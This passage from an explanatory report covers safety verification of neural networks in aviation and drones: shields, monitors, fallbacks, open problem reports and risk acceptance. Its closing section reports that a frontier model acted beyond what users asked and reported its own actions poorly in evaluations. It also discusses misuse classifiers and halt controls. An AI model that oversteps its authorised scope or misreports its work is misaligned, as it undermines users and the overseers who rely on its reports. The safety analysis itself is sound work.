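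2. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, checked the probably safe boxes. Any box with a counterexample joined the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering program merged the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones.

The second step, which turns a probable result into a proof, took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors, far longer than the other steps. Corsi and colleagues tried to simplify the merged boxes further by rewriting them as a logical formula, but the formula was slightly slower to check than the boxes, so they left it out of the tests.

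They tested the method in Particle World, the simple two-dimensional world, and on a robot that finds its way through an unknown arena using only its own sensors:

| | Particle World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Running time, shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Running time, shield on in unsafe regions | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
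| Verifier checked the safe boxes | Yes | No |

The running times are relative to an agent without a shield. In Particle World, the shield still ran several times as often as it needed to change an action, partly because a single bad input makes a whole box count as unsafe, and partly because merging boxes takes in safe space around them.

Searching the boxes takes time as well. For one robot, the shield ran in only 1.3 per cent of steps. Keeping it always on made the running time 4.5 times as long, so the expected running time was about 1.05 times the original (1 + 0.013 × 3.5), but the measured time was 1.6 times the original. The search probably accounts for most of the difference, although the robot may also have taken a different number of steps.

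For robot navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time. This matters more here than when deciding whether to repair a network, because up to 0.5 per cent of a box that ε-ProVe calls safe may be unsafe, and the shield is off there. The low figures for robot navigation therefore show how much time the method can save, but only without the proof that makes it attractive.

A shield also requires a model of how the world responds to each action, and someone has to write the safety rules in formal logic. The shield picks a safe action, which may not be a good one. For example, an agent that always turns away from a narrow gap will never hit the walls, but it may never reach its target.

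### Errors near the border

If the monitor and the drone's network use the same wind gauge, an error in the gauge cannot make the monitor miss an input in the failure region. A reading of 9.8 metres per second produces a distance of 2.1 metres whatever the true wind is, and this satisfies the property. The monitor can miss a failure when the two get different readings. Suppose the monitor has its own gauge, which reads 9.8 while the network's reads 10.3. The network then sets a distance of 1.85 metres, which violates the property, and the monitor does nothing. Rounding the reading for only one of them can have the same effect. If the readings can differ by at most 0.5, the developer should extend every stored box by 0.5 on each side.

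Sharing a sensor is not enough when the right output depends on the true situation rather than the measured one. An ACAS Xu network may give the correct advisory for the intruder's measured direction and the wrong one for its true direction. To rule this out, the developer must check each advisory against all the true positions that the measurement allows. This adds a strip of unsafe inputs along every border between two advisories, including borders where the network agrees with the table.

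The monitor may also react too late. On the pendulum, one bad command from the network could push the rod from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. Nesti and colleagues say that a monitor should therefore predict the next state and use that prediction to decide when to switch. Their own monitor didn't do this, because computing time on the hardware was limited and their ellipsoid already left a wide margin, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The drone also needs a margin for rising wind here, as in its take-off limit.

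### Switching back and forth

The network keeps the drone 2 metres from the wall when the wind is just below 10, and the fallback moves it to 5 metres when the wind is just above 10. If the wind hovers around 10, the drone will keep flying 3 metres out and back, which wastes battery power and could be more dangerous than staying at either distance.

The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to the network than for leaving it. The drone's fallback could take over when the wind reaches 10 and hand back control only when it drops below 8. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum example, the safe controller takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and keeps control until xᵀPx falls below 0.1. The drawback is that the fallback runs longer than the map requires. The developer can also bring the fallback's output closer to the network's. If the drone's fallback set 2.5 metres instead of 5, the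 jump at the border would shrink to half a metre.

Switching is less of a problem for the ACAS Xu hybrid. Outside the stored boxes, the network's advisories match the table's, so switching between the two should add few changes of advice to those the table alone would make. The software must still pass on the previous advisory at every switch, because ACAS Xu uses it to choose the next one.

### Fallbacks that fail

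A fallback can also be wrong. When Boniol and colleagues tested the ten Reluplex properties on the exact tables, four failed on at least one table. Property 8 held, so falling back on the table would correct the error that Reluplex found in the network. Property 7 failed on two of the five tables, and a hybrid would reproduce those failures. Property 2 failed on three, but its original wording depends on scores that the diagrams do not contain, so this result must refer to a different version of the property.

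Boniol and colleagues point out that such results raise the question of whether the table or the property is the proper standard. Either can be wrong, as the conflicts in the airliner tables showed. A developer who falls back on a table should therefore check its advice inside the stored boxes rather than assume that an approved table is correct everywhere.

Even a correct fallback can take over too late to prevent a collision. Bak and Tran traced one collision to an ownship that was too slow to escape, so handing over to another source of turn advisories would probably not have helped.

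The drone also cannot use its usual retreat in a narrow shaft. In a 6-metre-wide shaft, the fallback distance of 5 metres leaves only 1 metre to the opposite side, so the developer needs a different fallback for shafts or has to keep the drone out of them.

Developers therefore need to test the fallback from the states in which it will take over, with realistic speeds and delays. Nesti and colleagues simulated the pendulum from many points on the edge of the ellipsoid and varied the model's parameters by 5 per cent. The safe controller recovered every time, but they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. If the fallback is simple enough, the developer can get stronger assurance by running a verifier on it with the stored boxes as the input condition.

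### Handing over to a person

If no automatic fallback exists, the system may have to call a human operator, which is much slower. An operator watching several drones may need more than the three seconds assumed for an airliner's pilot just to work out which drone is in trouble. The hand-over therefore has to begin further from the failure region, which makes hand-overs more frequent.

Too many calls can make the operator less reliable. In the earlier example of a fleet with 200,000 encounters a year, 20 encounters enter region B and 2 of them lead to near-collisions. Suppose the developer merges the region's boxes generously and adds a margin for the operator's reaction time, and that encounters enter the enlarged region 100 times as often. The operators would then get 2,000 calls a year. In 99 out of 100 calls, the aircraft would not have entered the original failure region, and only one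 call in 1,000 would prevent a near-collision. People who keep finding nothing wrong will probably start to respond more slowly. A mild form of this problem already exists in aviation, where false alerts from today's airliner system add to pilots' workload, as Christensen and colleagues note.

An operator can also make a mistake, as the Waymo employee did with the school bus. Where possible, the system should do something safe on its own while it waits, such as moving the drone back from the wall, so that a late or missing answer doesn't cause an accident.

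Calling a person makes little sense for region A, which leads only to unnecessary turns. The fleet enters it 4,000 times a year, and interrupting an operator each time would be more disruptive than letting the drone make the turn.

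## Releasing with a known failure region

Letting the drone make its unnecessary turns means releasing it with a known defect. Aviation regulators routinely approve software with known problems. If the record of a problem is still open when they approve the product, they call it an open problem report (OPR).

The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-189, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), sets out the American procedure. It applies to electronic systems on type-certificated aircraft whose failure could have serious effects, though developers may propose a different method. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) has almost the same wording because the two agencies developed the text together. The European consultation, which also covered a document on electronic hardware, drew 420 comments from 33 organisations. According to EASA's *Regular update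 of AMC-20* (2020), none disagreed with the proposal, and several companies were already sorting their open problems under an older scheme.

### Four classes of problem

Aviation safety assessments grade the effect of a failure as Minor, Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic. Developers use these grades to sort open problems into at least four classes:

| Class | What belongs in it | Example for a neural network |
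|---|---|---|
| Significant | Problems that could have a Major or worse effect, or could break operating rules | Wrong advice that can lead to a near-collision |
| Functional | Other problems that affect what the system does | An unnecessary turn |
| Process | Departures from the development process that cannot affect safety or function | A late signature on a review of the training data |
| Life Cycle Data | Other errors in the project's documents and records | A wrong date in the description of the training data |

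If several classes fit, the developer must choose the highest. The class depends on how bad the effect could be, however rarely it occurs. In the invented fleet with three failure regions, region A causes 4,000 unnecessary turns a year and would probably be Functional. Region C would be Significant because half of all entries into it could end in a near-collision, even though none of the 50,000 recorded encounters entered it.

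For every open report, the developer has to determine whether the problem calls for limits on use and whether it is related to other open reports. For a Significant or Functional problem, the developer also has to find the underlying technical cause. The developer should resolve a Significant problem before approval unless there is enough mitigation or justification to show that its effect on safety is acceptable. The circular does not quantify "enough", so that is open to argument between the developer and the authority.

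A developer can resolve a problem by fully mitigating it, without correcting the software. If a fallback provably covers a whole failure region and a formal review confirms this, the developer can close the report. Most reports that stay open are about regions that are only partly mitigated or not mitigated at all.

A company that supplies only the network may not know how serious a failure is. An unnecessary turn is harmless over open country but could take a drone into another aircraft's path in a busy corridor. A supplier who can't rule this out should classify the problem as Significant, and the drone's manufacturer can lower the class later. EASA gives the example of an engine losing thrust, which counts as Minor for the engine alone but may be much worse for the aircraft. The supplier also can't rely on a safeguard that somebody else controls, such as a rule in the operator's manual,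 without validating it with them.

An undecided box on a map should also be classified cautiously, as if the property failed there, until somebody shows otherwise. EASA's guidance discusses a similar case, in which a fault in the process leaves a requirement not completely verified. The developer may not classify this problem as Process, because nobody knows yet whether it affects safety.

### A model report

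The report below is for region A, and the drone's manufacturer has filled it in. The details are invented, but the fields follow the FAA's list, with a separate row for the technical cause:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification | OPR-014 |
| Affected item | Weights of the turn-advisory network, version 4.2, rounded to 16 bits, with checksum |
| Title | Unnecessary left turn for a slow, distant aircraft |
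| Description | The network advises a weak left turn where the original table gives "clear of conflict" |
| Conditions | Intruder 30,000 to 54,000 feet away, within 90° of the drone's nose, on a heading within 72° of the drone's, at up to 200 feet per second. Any drone speed. Every input in this box fails |
| Class | Functional |
| Related reports | OPR-015, on the undecided boxes around this region |
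| Technical cause | Probably too few training examples with slow, distant intruders |
| Mitigation or justification | The turn is gentle and ends when the drone leaves the region. No near-collision in 400,000 simulated entries |
| Limits on use | None |

The conditions are much more precise than those in most software problem reports. An engineer who writes that a display "sometimes freezes under heavy load" may never reproduce the problem. Here, anybody with the network can pick a point in the box and see the wrong advisory. If distances run up to 60,000 feet and intruder speeds up to 400 feet per second, the reader can also calculate that the box fills 4 per cent of the domain. The report should also say how the verifier established the label.

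The class needs better evidence than the recordings provide. About 1,000 of the 50,000 recorded encounters entered region A. Even if none of those led to a near-collision, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent, or 12 near-collisions a year, which is more than region B is expected to cause. With 400,000 simulated entries and no near-collision, the bound falls to 0.03 a year, provided the simulation is realistic.

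The technical cause is the hardest field to fill in for a neural network. In an ordinary program, an engineer might trace the unnecessary turn to a line that compares a distance in feet with a limit in metres. A network has no such line. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret a deep network's weights, which makes it hard to trace a requirement to the part of the network that implements it. Measuring which code a test runs doesn't help either, because every input uses all the neurons to some degree.

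The cause given in the model report is therefore a hypothesis about the training. The developer can test it by adding examples of slow, distant intruders, retraining the network and checking whether the region disappears. Any retraining can move failures, so the developer should also retrain without the extra examples. If the region disappears both times, the shortage of examples was probably not the cause. If testing rules out every hypothesis, the developer should record the cause as "unknown".

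Engineers look for the cause of a failure partly to find out where else the same mistake has caused problems. A complete map of the failure regions partly makes up for not knowing the cause, because it shows everywhere that the property fails. But it can't show whether the same weakness also violates a requirement that nobody has written down.

The FAA defines an error as a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation, but a network can fail without anyone having made such a mistake. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line after landing. Although nothing had broken, a network trained on images from all conditions had a squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon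 and under cloud. Paul and colleagues therefore list failure conditions that arise from a network's expected behaviour as well as from faults. In an open problem report, a night-time weakness like this would have to count as anomalous behaviour.

The developer also has to decide how many reports to write. One of the VerticalCAS networks had 49,428 failing pieces, too many for anyone to read a report on each. The developer can reasonably combine pieces that touch and have the same effect, but the combined report must take the class of its worst piece.

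### Who may accept the risk

In civil aviation, the developer classifies the problems and the authority approves the product, but the authority receives the summary of open reports only if it asks. Other fields divide the responsibility differently. The US military uses the safety standard MIL-STD-882E. Makers of medical devices follow the risk management standard ISO 14971 and, in the United States, report unresolved software anomalies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

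| Practice | Who accepts the risk | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | A program manager or, for higher risks, a more senior official | Severity and probability of an accident |
| FDA submissions | The manufacturer, subject to the FDA's review | Effect of each anomaly on safety and effectiveness, and the reason for not fixing it |
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer, under a policy set by its top management | Risk left after all controls, weighed against the medical benefit if necessary |
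| ALARP | The company that creates the risk, though a regulator or court may disagree | Cost of further measures compared with the risk they would remove |

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E uses a matrix of severity and probability to rate each risk as high, serious, medium or low. Its current version dates from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). A presentation published by the US defence industry association NDIA (2015) quotes the rule on who may accept each level of risk. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who heads procurement for a whole service such as the Air Force. A program executive officer may accept serious risks, and the program manager may accept the rest. A representative of the users must formally agree to every high or serious risk. The rule comes from an older instruction, and the Department of Defense's *DoDI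 5000.88* (2020) has since absorbed the part that contained it.

Suppose each drone in the example fleet flies for five years, and one near-collision in 50 becomes a fatal collision. Region B causes two near-collisions a year among 1,000 drones, so each drone has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fatal collision during its life. The standard's sample scale calls this "remote", a category that covers chances between one in a million and one in a thousand. A remote chance of a catastrophic accident is a serious risk, which the program manager could not accept alone. Region A produces frequent events of negligible severity, which is a medium risk, so the program manager could accept it without further approval.

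Warnings and training can reduce a risk, but no amount of either can move an accident into the "eliminated" category, according to another NDIA presentation. Acceptance of a risk applies only to a particular configuration and environment, as NDIA slides on the policy explain. A developer who retrains the network or sends the fleet to a busier region therefore needs a new acceptance. The developer also needs one if experience shows that the risk is higher than expected, according to the text of the standard quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7*.

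The FDA's 2023 guidance on software in medical devices recommends that manufacturers list every unresolved anomaly, explain how they found it and identify its root cause "where possible". That qualification suits neural networks better than the FAA's wording does. The manufacturer also has to consider how the anomaly might affect the device's operators, and give a risk-based reason for leaving it in place.

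ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk, but it requires the manufacturer to try a safer design first, then protective measures, and only then warnings. The manufacturer may argue that the benefits outweigh an otherwise unacceptable risk only if further risk control is not practicable. By this standard, a developer could not skip a practicable repair by arguing that the network prevents more collisions than it causes. The manufacturer must also judge all the remaining risks together and tell users about the significant ones.

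The ALARP test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A company may stop reducing a risk only when the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For region B, one fatal collision per 50 near-collisions means 0.04 fatal collisions a year, or 0.2 over five years. If each kills one person, and the developer values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly the figure in British government appraisals, removing the region is worth £400,000. The law does not fix a ratio for "grossly". With a factor of 3, the developer would have to make any repair that costs less than £1.2 million. For region C, the same calculation gives a limit between zero and £3.6 million, because the true number of near-collisions could be anywhere from zero to six a year. Collecting more recordings might then be the most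 sensible use of money.

These rules about who signs matter because employees can easily accept a risk without their superiors noticing. In 2017, Boeing's engineers found that a warning on the 737 MAX did not work on aircraft without an optional display. The warning should have appeared when the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow disagreed. A company review concluded that the fix could wait for a planned software update. Boeing said in May 2019 that its senior leaders had not been involved and had learned of the problem only after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed 189 people. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the crash, because the warning could have helped mechanics find a miscalibrated sensor.

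The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is meant to prevent this kind of confusion. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must assign for systemic risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A drone developer could divide responsibilities the same way, so that the team that owns a failure region is not the only one judging whether it is acceptable.

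### Aviation's rules for machine learning in late 2026

Aviation still has no finished standard for machine learning. The main draft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, comes from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE. Their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

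In one line on known failures, the slides treat a deployed model like any other software, which has to be correct to qualify but may still have open problem reports. They do not explain how to tell a correct model with an open problem from an incorrect one. They also describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted error, which could create a loophole. If the requirement is 99 per cent correct advisories, a network with a failure region in the remaining 1 per cent meets it, and the developer might see no problem to report. A separate requirement for the dangerous situations, like the ACAS Xu properties, would close this loophole.

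The first issue will also be limited to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, which includes ACAS Xu but not robots trained by trial and error. It goes no higher than design assurance level C, which is for functions whose failure would have a Major effect, so it would exclude a collision-avoidance network if the safety assessment rated wrong advice as Hazardous.

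EASA's rules are not final either. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the agency's first proposal closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them by September. The agency also released a new draft of its guidance, the first to cover reinforcement learning and systems that work without a person present. It accepted comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

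In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask developers, including what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers edge cases, and how unexpected behaviour will be detected and managed after deployment. A map would help a developer answer the first two. None of the questions is directly about which known failures remain, so AMC 20-189 is still the more useful guide to reporting them.

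The FAA decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, one below C, and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA also worries that the draft standard focuses on how developers build a network and pays too little attention to the network they deploy. It expects applicants to state measurable requirements, for example on expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed network meets them. A verifier's map is this kind of evidence because it describes the finished network, regardless of how the developer trained it.

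### Objections to accepting known defects

Accepted defects can accumulate. Twenty regions that each cause a near-collision once in ten years together cause two a year, as many as region B causes. The FAA's circular does not limit how many reports may stay open, or for how long. Defects can also combine with other faults. The defect in the 737 MAX warning seemed unimportant until a sensor gave wrong readings.

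The duty to look for links between reports and ISO 14971's duty to judge all remaining risks together partly address the problem. A developer can also limit the total risk of all open regions and set a deadline for reviewing each report. Limiting the number of reports would work less well, because the developer could meet the limit by merging them. Fixing everything is not obviously safer, because many of the failures that Adams studied at IBM came from earlier fixes. This is a reason to fix defects together in a well-tested update, but it does not justify leaving them unfixed forever.

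Consent is a harder problem, because an operator who reads the summary report can decide not to buy the drone, but the pilot of another aircraft cannot opt out of the risk. The circular provides for sending the summary to the affected companies and, on request, to the authority, but does not mention the public. In the military system, the user representative speaks for the equipment's operators, who may not be the people at risk. Even people who know about a defect may be unable to keep the system out of use. Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend its service at school times, and Waymo refused.

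The usual reply is that the authority decides on the public's behalf, and that refusing approval is also risky because a drone without the network might avoid fewer collisions. This argument is convincing only if the authority has seen the failure region and compared the network with realistic alternatives, including a repaired version. If an easy repair was available, the people exposed to the risk have good reason to complain. Publishing a short account of what can go wrong, how often, and why the developer accepted it would at least let them object.

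An attacker can use an exact, published map of the failure regions to choose where to fly. Keeping the map secret helps only while the network is also secret, since anyone with a copy of the network can run a verifier on it. A drone can also crash or be stolen, and one that stores the boxes in which it abstains carries a version of the map on board. The first issue of the machine-learning standard won't resolve this problem because it leaves out information security, and a separate EUROCAE report on that subject is still a draft.

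Developers can limit what they disclose without hiding the defect. The authority and the companies that install the network need the exact boxes. Operators need the resulting limits on use, and the public needs to know the kind of failure and its estimated frequency. A limit on use can reveal part of the region, but a broad limit reveals much less than a box's coordinates.

The developer should still assume that the map of failure regions will eventually leak. If an attacker could steer an encounter into a region and cause serious harm, the developer should repair that region or cover it with a fallback before release, even if accidental entries are rare. If the map leaks after release, somebody must decide again whether to accept the risk, because the earlier decision was made for a different environment.

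## Choosing a response, with a worked comparison

A developer who accepts a failure region should be able to explain why repairing it, avoiding it or handing over inside it would have been worse. Six questions help with this comparison, and their order matters because the answer to an early question can make later questions unnecessary.

1. Is the region real? If the deployed network does not reproduce the failure, or the inputs cannot occur, the developer corrects the map or the property and looks again.
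2. How severe is it? This depends on how often the system enters the region, what happens there, and whether somebody could steer it in. If the worst plausible result is a nuisance, the developer can usually record the defect and release the network.
3. Is there a trusted fallback that works inside the region?
4. Can the operator or a monitor observe the boundary in time? If neither can, narrowing and handing over will both fail.
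5. Can the developer fully verify a changed network again? If not, a repair may replace a known failure with an unknown one.
6. How soon is the decision needed? A restriction can take effect the same day, whereas a repair needs a new map, new tests and often a new approval.

The questions about the fallback and the boundary come before the one about verifying a changed network because their answers show what the developer can do immediately.

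For the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, most of the answers are favourable. Simulation and a verifier both found the failure, so it is real. The original tables satisfy the property and could serve as a fallback, and a monitor can read the same inputs as the network. The network is also small enough to verify again after a repair. But a counterexample does not show how often such encounters occur, so the developer would still have to estimate the severity.

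| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A few compact regions in a network that otherwise works well | Thousands of failing pieces, or no way to check the behaviour elsewhere |
| Retraining | Scattered failures, or a gap in the training data | An urgent deadline, or new failures after every round |
| Narrowing | A boundary that the operator can see and stay away from | A boundary that depends on other aircraft or sudden gusts |
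| Abstention | A fast monitor and a fallback tested inside the region | Frequent needless hand-overs, or a fallback that takes over too late |
| Acceptance | Slight harm, or a fix that would add more risk than it removes | Serious harm, a possible attacker, or an easy repair |
| Withdrawal | A replacement that does the job at least as well | A replacement that causes more harm than the network |

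### The example fleet

The hypothetical drone fleet has 200,000 encounters a year. Region A causes 4,000 unnecessary turns, region B causes 2 near-collisions, and region C causes up to 6 more. The developer considers three ways to reduce the total of up to 8 near-collisions a year.

A repair removes all three regions, but the repaired network makes new errors in 1 of every 20,000 encounters, or 10 a year. If one in 20 of these errors leads to a near-collision, the repair leaves 0.5 near-collisions a year.

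Narrowing would work if regions B and C occur only when the drone itself is flying fast, because a speed limit would then keep it out of both. The operators would have to give up the 3 per cent of missions that need the higher speed. If pilots keep to the limit in 95 per cent of the encounters that would otherwise enter one of the regions, the remaining 5 per cent would still cause up to 0.4 near-collisions a year.

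The drone stores boxes around the two regions and hands control to a simple fallback whenever it enters one. The boxes are larger than the regions and cause about 2,000 hand-overs a year. In up to 32 of these, the drone actually enters a region. The fallback fails in 1 of 100 such cases, which leaves up to 0.32 near-collisions a year. The other 1,970 or so hand-overs are unnecessary, but every switch carries a slight risk. If switching causes a near-collision once in 10,000 times, it adds about 0.2 a year.

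| Response | Calculation | Near-collisions a year | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all three regions | 2 + 6 | Up to 8 | 4,000 unnecessary turns |
| Repair | 10 × 1/20 | 0.5 | Repairing and verifying the network |
| Narrowing | 8 × 5% | Up to 0.4 | 3% of missions, and the unnecessary turns |
| Handing over | 32 × 1/100 + 1,970 × 1/10,000 | Up to 0.52 | A monitor and a fallback, and the unnecessary turns |

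Each of the three measures is far better than doing nothing, but the differences between them are too small to trust. The repair's error rate of 1 in 20,000, for example, corresponds to two or three errors in the 50,000 recorded encounters. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.8 near-collisions a year.

### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the order changes:

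| Assumption | Repair | Narrowing | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.50 | **0.40** | 0.52 |
| Pilots comply 90% of the time | **0.50** | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| New errors cause harm once in 40 times | **0.25** | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| The fallback fails in 1 of 200 real entries | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.36** |
| No encounter ever enters region C | 0.50 | **0.10** | 0.40 |

Narrowing is better than the repair only if compliance is above 93.75 per cent, because 6.25 per cent of 8 is 0.5. The developer should therefore find out how often pilots comply, or have the software enforce the speed limit. With 99 per cent compliance, narrowing would leave 0.08 near-collisions.

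Most of the figure of 8 is uncertain, because 6 of it is the upper bound for region C. If no encounter ever enters that region, narrowing and handing over both look better. The repair would still leave 0.5 near-collisions a year, because its remaining harm comes from the new errors, so it would prevent only 1.5 a year instead of 7.5.

An attacker would change the ranking of the responses again. Suppose somebody tries once a week to fly an aircraft into position for region C. If the drones hand over, the fallback must handle 52 more entries a year, and the total rises to about 1.04 near-collisions a year. Under the speed limit, an attempt works only if the drone is flying too fast. If drones do so 5 per cent of the time, the total is about 1.7, and an attacker who can pick out the fast drones will cause more. The repair then looks best, at 0.5, but only until the attacker gets a copy of the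 new network and searches it for errors.

The option with the fewest near-collisions is also not automatically the best choice. Keeping the old network under a speed limit prevents 0.1 more near-collisions a year than switching to the repaired one. Assuming one death per 50 near-collisions, £2 million per death prevented and a factor of 3 for gross disproportion, as in the previous section, that difference justifies spending no more than £12,000 a year. For a fleet of 1,000 drones, 3 per cent of missions is almost certainly worth more than that. Until the repair is available, though, the speed limit prevents up to 7.6 near-collisions a year, which justifies spending up to £912,000 a year by the same calculation. The speed limit can therefore be justified now but not in six months, once the repaired network is available.

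### Why region A can stay

Region A may be better left alone, even though the drones enter it far more often than the other two. Handing control to the fallback there too would add at least 4,000 switches a year. At one near-collision per 10,000 switches, that would add at least 0.4 near-collisions a year, while the turns cause at most 0.03, based on the 400,000 simulated entries.

A speed limit would not help because region A occurs at every drone speed. All the other conditions in its box describe the intruder, so a rule that excluded the region would have to ground the fleet.

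A repair looks more attractive because in this example it also removes region A with no added downside, but region A is 80 times the size of region B, and correcting it may be the main disturbance to the rest of the network. If correcting A causes half of the new errors, a repair limited to B and C would leave 0.25 near-collisions a year instead of 0.5, but it would also leave the 4,000 unnecessary turns. Leaving A alone is then the better choice if one near-collision is worse than 16,000 unnecessary turns. The developer can run both repairs and compare them. If region A stays, it needs an open problem report.

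### A restriction now and a repair later

The responses can be used in sequence, and the best plan often starts with a measure that the developer would not want to keep permanently. An unrestricted fleet can expect up to 0.67 near-collisions a month, more than any of the three measures would leave in a whole year. Suppose the repair takes six months, including verification. Without an interim measure, the fleet can expect up to 4 near-collisions in that time and 0.25 in the following six months. Keeping the speed limit in place until the repair is ready reduces the year's total from 4.25 to 0.45, but the operators lose 1.5 per cent of the year's missions.

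The developer can also use both interim measures at once. The speed limit reduces the 32 real entries to 1.6, and the fallback fails in 1 of 100 of those, so almost all of the remaining 0.21 near-collisions a year come from needless hand-overs. This calculation assumes that the two measures fail independently. They would fail together if a faulty speed sensor let the drone exceed the limit and also made the monitor miss the stored boxes.

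The speed limit should stay until a new map of the repaired network shows that the old regions are gone and that no serious new ones have appeared. A good record under the limit is not enough, because those flights don't test the new network at high speed. If the new map shows where the 10 new errors a year occur, the developer can also repair those or store boxes around them.

Stored boxes are valid for only one version of the network. If a drone receives new weights but keeps the old boxes, it hands over control where the network now works and keeps using the network where new failures may have appeared. The weights and boxes should therefore arrive in a single update. The speed limit should also depend on the version each drone is running, since some drones will be switched off or out of contact when the update goes out.

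### When to withdraw or replace the network

Whether to withdraw the network depends on what would replace it. Suppose an older avoidance program would cause 3 near-collisions a year in the same fleet. The unrepaired network causes between 2 and 8, depending on region C, so it is unclear which is safer. With a speed limit, the network causes at most 0.4 and is clearly better than the older program. If there is no replacement, withdrawing the network means grounding the fleet, which would prevent all near-collisions but also stop all missions.

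Some signs suggest that further work on the network is not worthwhile. Retraining may have reached its maximum number of rounds, with failures appearing somewhere else on each new map. The fallback may be in control so often that the network contributes little, as happened when the wall-inspecting drone with one large box used its fallback in half of all inspections. Or the network may fail in conditions that the operator cannot avoid and no fallback can handle.

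A developer should also withdraw a network when the reason for using it no longer applies. The ACAS Xu networks were meant to save memory, and the exact compressed tables of Boniol and colleagues now do that too. For encounters with a single intruder, switching to those tables makes more sense than repairing the networks.

### When the map is incomplete

The verifier often runs out of time before it finishes the map. Suppose it leaves 1 per cent of the domain undecided, and 100 of the 50,000 recorded encounters enter that part. The fleet would then enter it 400 times a year, causing anywhere from no near-collisions, if all of it were safe, to 200, if all of it were as dangerous as region C. That range is too wide to justify a permanent response, but the drones can hand over in the undecided boxes for now.

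Meanwhile, the verifier should work first on the boxes that encounters enter most often, whatever their size. If ten boxes account for 90 of the 100 recorded entries and all ten turn out to be safe, only about 40 undecided entries a year remain.

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have far less information to work with. They have test results and records of use, but no map showing the boundaries of the regions where a model fails. Two decisions from the autumn of 2026 show how they choose a response without such a map.

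OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release over safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it correctly reported what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems also said that the model went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

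These evaluations show what kind of misbehaviour occurs in the tests and how often. They don't define the set of requests that cause it, so OpenAI had no list of conditions to exclude or hand over. It held back the whole model, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a safeguard was not good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous uses. These classifiers do the job of the monitor in a system that abstains, but they have to recognise dangerous requests without a map of the failure regions, and they can be wrong about requests that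 nobody has tested. Anthropic also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had restricted a model by subject. *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a version of the company's powerful Mythos model, released widely in June with cybersecurity tasks blocked. A limit like this is easy to state, but it also excludes people who want to protect their own systems. With a map of the model's failure regions, Anthropic could have set a narrower limit.

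Stopping is a more practical fallback for a research model than for a drone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and that the output of its most capable research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. If a drone's collision-avoidance system stopped giving advice in the middle of an encounter, it could cause a collision.

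Holding a model back disadvantages the developer, which puts pressure on whoever makes the decision. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks as a precaution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that this is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power but considers contested judgements practically unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. The evidence so far favours Lifland on this point. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, treats full safety cases as a goal and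 acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

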